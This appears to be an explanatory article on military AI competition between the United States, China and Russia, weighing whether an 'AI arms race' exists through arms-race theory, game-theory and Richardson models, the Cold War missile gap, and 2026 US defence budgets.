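# Military AI competition between states and the secrecy of authoritarian governments

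## What is meant by an AI arms race, and what is hidden from view

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces and security services to sort intelligence, choose targets, steer drones, break into foreign computer networks and run their offices. The United States and China are the main competitors in developing it, and Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India, Iran and several European states also have programmes. Each government invests partly because it expects its rivals to invest, which is why many officials and journalists speak of an "AI arms race". Some scholars think the phrase is wrong. The disagreement matters because a government that believes it is in a race may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. It is hard to settle because some competitors disclose little about what they are building or the rules their forces must follow.

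### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military strength largely in response to one another. The textbook case is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany expanded its fleet, Britain began building more and better battleships to stay ahead, and Germany then built more of its own. A state that replaces its tanks because they are old, or because a factory needs the orders, is not in an arms race.

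States that don't want war can still end up in an arms race through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies ended up with a weapon that made soldiers suffer more but gave neither side a significant advantage.

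Arming in reply is not always a mistake, though. The political scientist Charles Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming is a state's best policy when its circumstances require it, even at the risk of war, but that an unnecessary build-up makes the state less safe.

### What armed forces do with AI

Decision-support software sorts information and recommends actions to a person. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when it was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* (2026) describes the present version, which Palantir runs. At a demonstration, an officer selected a row of trucks on a satellite feed, and within seconds the software suggested a weapon, calculated fuel and ammunition, and generated a strike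 plan. Maven helped to produce thousands of targets in the opening weeks of the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* cites a White House count of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. It is uncertain how much of that pace was due to the software. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the Times that much of the American advantage came from the volume of data and the skill of the people using it.

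An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that produces a podcast on large-scale risks, Scharre pointed out that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Once the crew of a US warship switches on its automatic mode, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down, because people would react too slowly. Offensive weapons are also gradually becoming more autonomous. Pilots originally steered Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it strikes, but two US officials told the Times that Russia is now building versions that pick their own targets.

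Cyber operations are harder to see and in some respects more advanced. Stuxnet, the malicious program that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges on networks with no internet connection, so it had to work without instructions from the people who released it. More recently, the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has been testing Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the agency uses it to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and is gauging whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks.

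Mythos is a general-purpose model, built for sale to all kinds of customers, and armed forces now buy such models on a large scale. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the US Department of War (2026), has a project named GenAI.mil to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models. Maven contains a military version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies to develop military applications of the companies' most advanced models.

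A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. AI is a clear case, since the same model can draft office memos and rank targets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a narrow range of uses and requires facilities that outsiders can observe. Military AI is harder for a rival to count than battleships were, and much of the dispute over the term "arms race" stems from this difficulty.

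### The dispute over the term

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary at the Pentagon, said there might be such a race, "but we're not yet in it". Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* covered a report in which the Dutch nonprofit PAX instead saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race".

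Scharre argued against the phrase "AI arms race" in 2021, using a test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. For Wallace, an arms race requires two or more states to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time. The pressure of their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, must cause the increases. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. By Wallace's figures, military spending historically grew by an average of 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, but by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes as much as 20 to 25, during arms races.

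Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and interdependence, but he rejected the label "arms race" because spending on military AI was too low. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. In the later interview, he put the share at about 1 per cent and called it "not even a priority".

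Scharre's figure is a share of the budget, while Wallace's threshold is a growth rate. If the threshold applies to total military spending, as Wallace's wording implies, Scharre's figure is enough to show that AI spending did not push growth past it. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to increase its AI spending from $5 billion to $75 billion in a single year, which was not happening. But if the threshold applies only to AI spending, the 0.7 per cent share doesn't show whether it was met, because a small programme can double every year and stay small for quite a while.

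He also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that most of its effect on national power may come through the civilian economy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, gave the Times the same comparison, and James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, adds that there is no agreed measure of who is ahead. The objection seems right about "the AI race" as a whole, but it is less persuasive against claims about particular weapons, because states can race to build drones that choose their own targets.

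People who say that a race is under way base their case mainly on how states behave. The Times account begins with a parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China displayed drones that could fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was lagging and pressed American companies to speed up. By March 2026 the start-up Anduril was producing similar-looking aircraft in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. This sequence fits the ordinary definition of an arms race, in which each side reacts to the other. However, the account depends on unnamed officials, and production was already scheduled, so it may not have been a response to the parade. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also describe arms race dynamics as "already observable" and expect smaller wars to speed them up by showing what works in battle.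 They caution that their probability judgements concern the direction of an effect, not its size.

Officials use the phrase too. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, writes of "the AI arms race" in the January 2026 strategy and concludes that "speed wins". When he launched the strategy, he complained that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", as Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* reports. Taken literally, this means only one side was racing, which would fail Wallace's test. Such statements are good evidence of what leaders believe, or want legislators to believe. Lewis regards most talk of arms races as a way to press for money, criticise incumbents or call for measures against perceived risks, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how the same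 talk is used to argue against regulating AI companies.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, scholars have no common definition even for nuclear arms races, and Scharre acknowledges that some definitions have no numerical threshold. In his 1958 essay *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they build better weapons. He thought the qualitative kind safer. Competition in AI is largely qualitative, and a test based on spending could miss it, since better software may not cost much more than the software it replaces.

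The spending criterion is also the one that most needs current figures, as Scharre's number is six budgets old:

- The Pentagon's latest request, as the Times reported it in April 2026, included more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. Set beside the $5 billion of 2020, that would be growth of about 17 per cent a year before inflation, well inside Wallace's range. But the earlier figure covers AI research and the later one covers autonomous systems, so the comparison is suggestive at best.
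- World military spending reached $2.88 trillion in 2025, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, 41 per cent more than a decade earlier. That is about 3.5 per cent a year, below even Wallace's normal rate, though a world average can conceal two rivals who are spending much faster.
- Private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, Chatham House estimates. Wallace's test leaves private money out. Scharre did as well, on the ground that most private AI investment has nothing to do with weapons, but that reason does not cover money invested in defence firms.

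China and Russia publish no comparable budget line. By Wallace's test, then, nobody has shown that an AI arms race exists, and the figures needed to rule one out are also missing. By the looser definition of mutual response, the case is stronger for combat drones than for AI in general. Some writers prefer an intermediate term. Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and colleagues (2025), in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, find a middle ground in which security, economic and status motives mix and states rarely use their opportunities to cooperate. Scharre calls it an "adoption competition" because he puts the US military at least five years behind the commercial frontier, so a gap of some months between American and Chinese laboratories hardly matters. The use of Claude in the Iran campaign suggests that this lag has shrunk, at least in places.

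Scharre still warned that armed forces might hand decisions to machines merely to keep pace with each other, and might field systems before testing them properly. He also advised governments to stop announcing an arms race, because doing so encourages rivals to take shortcuts.

### What "unbridled" adds

An arms race is unbridled when neither agreements nor the rivals' own restraint limits what they build. An arms race can also continue within limits. The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing in nuclear weapons for years under treaties that capped some of those weapons.

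International agreements place few limits on military AI. The Times identifies only one major accord between China and the United States on AI weaponry, a nonbinding 2024 pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and says that Russia has made no commitments. States also restrain themselves through laws, testing requirements, and officers' reluctance to trust machines they do not understand. Hegseth's strategy loosens some of this restraint in the United States. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using systems that do not reliably do what their users intend, and he creates a board that can waive requirements. Some legal limits remain, because the board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into statute and the contracts he orders are for "any lawful use".

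In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage also calls the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) "unbridled". He argues that the pace itself pushes companies and states to cut corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise deals with a contest for one decisive technology that at most one party could win. The claim that such a contest exists is different from the claim that armies are racing to field drones, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Sarah Kreps, unlike Brundage, thinks the danger comes chiefly from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do.

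### Hidden activity and hidden rules

Outsiders may be unable to see a state's military activity, the rules it imposes on that activity, or both. The activity covers programmes, budgets, factories and deployments. The rules are the laws, directives and orders that determine who may use a system, after what tests and with whose approval. A government can reveal either and conceal the other. China displayed its drones in Beijing, but spectators could not tell from the aircraft whether a human must approve each shot. The United States did roughly the reverse in January 2026, when Hegseth published a blunt policy statement and placed some of the initiatives in a classified annex.

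A closed state is one, usually authoritarian, whose press, courts and legislature cannot force its government to disclose what it does. Of these states, China has the largest military programme. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party, and no Chinese newspaper or court can compel them to explain themselves. In the United States, by contrast, Google employees protested when word of Project Maven spread through the company, and Google eventually withdrew. But states are closed to different degrees, and Probasco learned a good deal about Chinese systems by analysing thousands of PLA procurement documents. Open states also conceal things deliberately. The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, as saying that he wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the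 black curtain".

Knowing that a rule does not exist takes positive evidence, because a hidden rule is easily mistaken for a missing one. Such evidence exists for the United States. Scharre, who helped to write the US policy, says that it does not require a human "in the loop" for every use of force, although many people assume that it does and senior officers often talk as if it did. Russia's lack of international commitments is on record, but it does not show what orders Russian units have about letting the Lancet drone choose a target. The evidence on China falls somewhere between these two cases. Serving and former PLA officers have told Scharre that they want humans "on" or "above" the loop, in a supervising role, which is some evidence of a preference but weak evidence of a rule.

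Failing to find a rule is stronger evidence that it does not exist when outsiders would probably have found it if it did. Let r be the probability, before anyone looks, that a rule exists, and d the probability that outsiders would find an existing rule. If they look and find nothing, the probability that the rule exists falls to r(1 − d) / (1 − rd). For illustration, let r be one half. In an open state where d is 0.9, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. In a closed state where d is 0.1, it falls only to about 47 per cent, so the outsider has learned almost nothing.

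A government that assumes a silent rival has no rules will prepare for an unrestrained opponent, and may drop some of its own restraints. If it instead takes the silence as reassurance, it may rely on safeguards that do not exist. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped to create Maven, warned the Times of an escalatory spiral in which both sides could end up fielding untested and unsafe systems "because we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us". A published rule shows what a government has ordered, but outsiders still need information about its activity to know whether its units obey.

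## How one state's military AI programme drives another's

The security dilemma explains why one state may respond to another's defensive programme with a programme of its own. The size of the response, and whether the competition ever stabilises, depend on what each side can see of the other and what it assumes about the rest. The best historical test is the US-Soviet nuclear missile competition, because the United States has since declassified much of what it believed about the Soviet force and what it later found. No government has released comparable records on military AI.

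### From a rival's act to a response

Suppose state Y begins testing drones that choose their own targets. State X sees part of this, perhaps a parade and a few test flights. Its analysts estimate how many such drones Y will have in a few years, what the software will let them do, and what Y wants them for. X's government then responds, perhaps by placing a larger drone order of its own or by proposing talks. Y sees part of that response, makes its own estimates about X, and responds in turn.

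Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the best-known description of this loop in September 1967. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes his central claim that actions on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Potential actions count because missiles and warships take years to build, so governments act on forecasts rather than wait for the finished weapon and respond too late. McNamara's example was missile defence. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* reproduces his argument that a heavy system deployed across the United States would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out.

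Secrecy strengthens this loop when X knows that Y has a programme but not how big it is, because X's analysts must then rely on assumptions about its size. A programme that X never notices provokes no response. Planners add a safety margin to the analysts' estimate. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, held that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" about an opponent's capabilities and intentions. Analysts and planners can therefore both allow for the same uncertainty. If analysts raise an estimate from 100 weapons to 150 to allow for what they may have missed, and planners add half again to be safe, X prepares for 225. Y then sees the weapons X buys without seeing that uncertainty led X to buy them.

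AI adds to the doubt, because a software update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks.

### When reassurance can stop a race

Whether talking can break the loop depends on which outcome each government most wants. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, show this. In both, each state decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain itself or build. The numbers run from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, with X's ranking first.

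In the prisoner's dilemma, each state's favourite outcome is to build while the other holds back:

| | Y restrains | Y builds |
|---|---|---|
| X restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| X builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here each state likes mutual restraint best:

| | Y restrains | Y builds |
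|---|---|---|
| X restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| X builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability X assigns to Y holding back, and treat the rankings as quantities. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to X, and building is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Building is always worth 1 more, so X would build even if it were certain that Y would hold back. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 1 + 3p and building 2 + p, so X does better to hold back whenever p is above one half. Two states with stag hunt preferences can end a race just by convincing each other that they will stop, and once they have stopped, neither gains by starting again.

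It is hard to convince a rival with a promise of restraint, though. Even a state that intends to build has reason to make one, because it does better if its rival holds back (3 rather than 2 in the second table). A closed state's promise therefore changes p very little unless a visible act backs it up.

States can cooperate more easily in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats every year, because each can threaten to resume building if it catches the other cheating. Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose both states have agreed to hold back, each values next year's result at 90 per cent of this year's, and a victim of cheating will build permanently once it finds out. With the numbers in the first table, a state is better off cheating only if it can keep the secret for at least seven years. The states would therefore need a way to detect cheating early enough to deter it, because reassurance alone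 would not sustain the agreement.

It is unclear which payoff table fits military AI. Poison gas, Scharre's example, left both armies worse off and gave neither an advantage, so mutual restraint would probably have suited both. A weapon that gave its only owner a lasting advantage would create a situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Governments do not yet know which kind of weapon they are buying, and they know even less about how their rivals rank the outcomes.

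### Richardson's equations

The games treat building as a yes-or-no decision. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist who died in 1953, instead asked how much each side builds. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, explains the idea in words: each country raises its arms in response to the other side's level, which is the threat, and holds back in response to its own level, which is the burden. In symbols:

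dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms held by states X and Y, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly X reacts to Y's arms, and the coefficient a measures how strongly the cost of X's own arms holds it back. The constant g covers whatever makes X arm regardless of how much Y has, such as an old grievance or an ambition. A negative g represents goodwill. The corresponding terms for Y are l, b and h, respectively.

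The levels stop changing when both rates are zero, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the two together gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If g and h are positive, these are positive only when kl is smaller than ab. The two sides also move towards the resting point only under this condition. Suppose Y adds one unit of arms. X eventually adds k/a units in reply, and Y then adds kl/ab units in response. Each round is smaller than the one before, so that the disturbance dies away, only when kl < ab.

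Let u and v be the distances of x and y from their resting levels. Then du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv, and the solutions grow or shrink at rates λ satisfying λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, and because a + b is positive, both are negative exactly when kl < ab.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of misjudgement. Let k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. Then ab − kl = 0.75, and each side settles at 15/0.75 = 20. Now suppose X overestimates Y's arms by half, seeing 1.5y, and so reacts as if k were 0.75. X then settles at 28 and Y at 24. Y judges X's arms correctly but still builds more because X really has more, so X's overestimate partly comes true.

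If both sides overestimate, the resting point climbs quickly and then disappears:

| Each side sees the other's arms as | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|
| their true size | 20 |
| 1.5 times their true size | 40 |
| 1.8 times | 100 |
| 1.9 times | 200 |
| 2 times | none |

When both sides overestimate each other exactly twofold, kl equals ab, and two evenly matched sides each add 10 units per period indefinitely. Above twofold, the growth accelerates. If only one side is mistaken, the same result requires a fourfold overestimate. The race is "unbridled" in the sense that each state still feels the burden of its own arms, but its reaction to the other exceeds that burden at every level, and no agreement sets a ceiling.

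The kind of error matters as well as its size. If X always believes that Y is hiding 10 units more than it shows, g in effect rises from 10 to 15, and the two sides settle at about 27 and 23. A fixed error of this sort, however large, raises the resting point but never removes it. Only an error that grows with the rival's arsenal can remove it. So an analyst who assumes "they have one more base that we haven't found" does less harm in the long run than one who assumes "we only ever see half of it". If X instead underestimates Y and sees only half of its arms, the sides settle at about 14 and 17. The race is smaller, but X has fallen behind without knowing it.

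The equations leave out a great deal. Neither state thinks ahead, bluffs, or holds back to see what the other will do. Spending has no upper limit, so it can exceed the size of the economy. Domestic politics enters only through g and h, which stay constant through elections, lobbying and changes of leader. The equations also use a single number to represent each side's arms, which is difficult for missiles and more difficult for software.

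The PRIO essay cites the economist Ron Smith for some evidence that models of this type describe military spending by pairs such as India and Pakistan. But two budgets can rise together because each state has its own reasons to spend. Arms Control Wonk recounts that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviet Union built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down. In Richardson's terms, he was saying that the Soviet reaction to American arms (l) was small and the Soviet Union's own motives for arming (h) were large, in which case American restraint would have achieved little.

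### The missile gap

The Soviet Union made its first successful long-range test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans came to believe their country was falling behind. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between the missiles the United States had planned and the missiles it expected the Soviet Union to have.

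CIA (1957), issued in December, judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs about a year after its first ones entered service, and 500 within two or at most three years. The following August, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) projected that it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The 1958 estimate was based on between four and six long-range test flights, and it reported "no direct evidence" of Soviet preparations to produce and deploy the missile. The figures of 100 and 500, which a footnote described as "selected arbitrarily", were meant to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do, not to predict what Moscow would order.

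By 1960 the agencies were trying to predict the actual force, and they disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs on launchers. The last row shows what US intelligence estimated when those dates arrived.

| Source of the figure | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 forecast | 150 | 400 |
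| Air Force, 1960 forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The September 1961 figure comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the department has since published with redactions. The 1963 figure is in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of that autumn. Even 10 to 25 was somewhat too high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a review written in 1968 by the agency's Howard Stoertz. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was therefore at least six times too large.

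Satellites did much to correct the American overestimate of Soviet ICBMs. Stoertz said in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the U-2 spy plane could not search a country spread over eight time zones, and that the United States could do so only after the change of administration in 1961. CIA (1975) also credits spies and intercepted communications. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many places they had suspected contained none, and two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places they had not suspected. Their estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, hardly changed, at 250 to 300 launchers, so Soviet secrecy had not inflated every estimate.

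The estimators had been able to search so little of the country that they were right to reason that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove there was none. Their mistake was to assume a large and steady build-up of the kind they thought Soviet strategy called for. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

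Some people saw the weakness at the time. In August 1960, when the agencies had not positively identified any operational launch site, the Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. He argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and judged the ICBM programme more accurately, but they judged shorter-range missiles poorly.

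Meanwhile, the United States was ordering more missiles and submarines. After Sputnik, an advisory group known as the Gaither Panel urged the government to raise its planned force of Polaris missile submarines from six to 18. A meeting record held by ICAAD, an advocacy group, shows that the Navy was working on a proposal for nine. In March 1961, six months before the revised estimate, Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, asked for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19 and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. He cited "great uncertainties as to the future capabilities of others" and compared the extra capacity, which "may never need to be used", to insurance.

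The timing somewhat weakens the case that secrecy caused the build-up. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks of taking office in January 1961, he had found the missile gap to be "exactly the reverse of what had been understood". If his recollection is right, the administration asked for more missiles in March although its defence secretary already believed that the United States was ahead.

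His memory may have simplified the events. In a briefing note dictated on 14 February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, called it an unpleasant fact that "we do not know precisely how many ICBMs" the Soviet Union had. Kent added that his office would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out. McNamara may also have been comparing existing forces, while Kennedy was insuring against future ones.

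The build-up after the correction is harder to blame on a mistaken estimate. In December 1962, more than a year later, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the number of strategic weapons that any reasonable person would call necessary and "double it and buy it". At a meeting on the defence budget the same day, Kennedy said, in an excerpt in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building." By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 on Polaris submarines. The missile gap is good evidence that secrecy can produce very large errors and that governments commit money before anyone corrects them. It is weaker evidence that the errors determined the size of the arsenal, because the demand for a wide margin continued after they were corrected.

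It also shows a limit of Richardson's equations, which describe what would happen if an error went on for ever. One side's sixfold error was beyond the fourfold threshold in the worked example, but it lasted only a few years, and the number of American launchers levelled off. Military AI may have no equivalent of the satellites that corrected the error, because a photograph can't show the rules inside a drone's software the way it shows a launch site in a forest.

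### Spiral or deterrence

The estimators of 1960 also disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the two ways of thinking behind such disputes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

In his spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes the other knows this too, so it reads the other's build-up as a sign of hostility. Threats and new weapons then make war more likely, and the remedy is to reassure the other state. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In his deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is watching for weakness. Concessions that would help prevent war in the spiral model encourage this state and make war more likely, so the remedy is to be strong and to look strong. The usual example is Hitler's Germany in the 1930s.

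The two game tables roughly capture the difference between the spiral and deterrence models. A spiral occurs when both states have stag hunt preferences but each fears that the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences. The deterrence model applies when that fear is justified.

A state can learn little about whether its rival wants security or expansion by watching it arm, because both kinds of state build weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that state X thinks its rival Y is equally likely to want either. If a security-seeker would arm with a probability of 80 per cent and an expansionist with a probability of 90 per cent, seeing Y arm raises the chance that it is expansionist only from 50 to 53 per cent. Y's response to X's policy is equally hard to interpret. If X stands firm and Y arms faster, someone who believes in deterrence will conclude that Y was aggressive all along, while someone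 who believes that arms races spiral will conclude that X provoked it.

Outsiders can also judge an open state's aims from budget fights, leaks, and ministers who have to defend a programme in public. A closed state supplies much less of this evidence. Its secrecy is also ambiguous, because it may be hiding plans for aggression or hiding weakness out of fear. The Soviet Union was hiding weakness, at least in part. The September 1961 estimate noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength" while most of the country's ability to strike the United States lay in bombers and submarines.

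When analysts also lack evidence of a rival's numbers, they start to estimate them from their beliefs about its aims. The Air Force's intelligence chief wrote in August 1960 that Soviet rulers would seek enough military superiority to force their will on the United States or destroy it, and he expected 700 launchers by mid-1963. His Army counterpart, who had the same intelligence, doubted that Soviet planners could trust any calculation that a given number of missiles would blunt American retaliation, and he expected 200. Citing the 700 launchers as proof of Soviet ambition would have been circular, because that estimate was based on a belief in Soviet ambition.

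A government unsure of its rival's aims tends to ask which mistake would do more damage. Let q be the probability that the rival is expansionist. If trusting an expansionist would do ten times as much damage as arming needlessly against a state that only wanted security, arming is the safer choice whenever 10q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above about 9 per cent. Few governments could be sure enough of a closed rival to put q below that. McNamara's advice to buy double followed the same logic, since he told Kennedy that they could not run the risk of having too few. However, the calculation leaves out how the rival will respond. If it only wanted security, it now has a better reason to arm and stronger doubts about X.

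Americans argued over McNamara's loop along these lines in the 1970s, according to Arms Control Wonk. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms control official, warned that unnecessary weapons would bring only a comparable Soviet response. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the action-reaction idea as a "portentous tautology" and thought the United States was not competing hard enough. Krepon concludes that the two powers always competed, though not always in lockstep, which is compatible with either model.

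A costly signal, an act that would demand too great a sacrifice for an expansionist to imitate, could distinguish the two kinds of state. Kennedy offered a similar signal in 1961, when he presented his emphasis on Polaris submarines, which could survive an attack because they were hard to find, as proof that the American posture was defensive. A Soviet planner could accept that argument and still see ten more submarines full of missiles. An equivalent signal in military AI might be a refusal to let drones attack without a person's approval. This would be a sacrifice if it made the drones slower or easier to jam, but a rival would learn from the refusal only if it could verify it.

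## What the United States, China and Russia are building, and whether they are reacting to each other

Whether today's powers are in a spiral depends on what each is building, when it decided to, and what prompted the decision. These facts can't be derived from a model. The United States publishes memos and budgets, so most of what outsiders know about its programme comes from official statements. They know about Chinese and Russian systems mainly from observing them at parades and on battlefields, or from the allegations of rivals, who may have reasons to exaggerate.

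### The American programme

The Department of War strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 consists largely of deadlines. The newest commercial AI models must reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also set up seven "pace-setting" projects, which report monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for work ranging from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and he tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The public text of the strategy requires regular figures on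 how fast units deploy AI but does not require figures on how often it fails.

In April 2026 the department asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a block of $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy:

| Purpose | Request, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Drones, in total | 53.6 |
| – buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles | 16.9 |
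| – defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| – supply networks for drone operations | 13.5 |
| – software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| – training, personnel and upkeep | 4.3 |
| Data centres and other computing for AI | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Extra money for the pace-setting projects | 0.5 |

Less than a third of the drone funding would buy drones, and nearly as much would go to counter-drone defenses. The $13 billion for autonomous systems that the Times reported in April is probably from the previous year's request.

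The steepest rise is in the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that tests drones with American commandos. Its budget would grow about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the group's money depended on a special one-time bill. The group replaces Replicator, a programme begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Replicator had struggled to meet its targets before the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026), so part of the increase may be for a second attempt at Replicator's goals.

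Congress may provide very little of this money. The one-time bill would go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). A month earlier, Hegseth was seeking $50 billion from the bill for autonomous and robotic systems, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

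The regular spending bill provides far less for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 8 per cent of the $75 billion the Pentagon wanted for the two together. The totals may not count the same things, and the bill is a committee's proposal, not law. The committee objects to funding drones with one-off sums, not to the drones themselves. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its last one-time grant almost a year after Congress passed it. The Pentagon may buy the drones anyway. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that without the extra money it would trade some of its "exquisite" weapons for cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons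 to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026).

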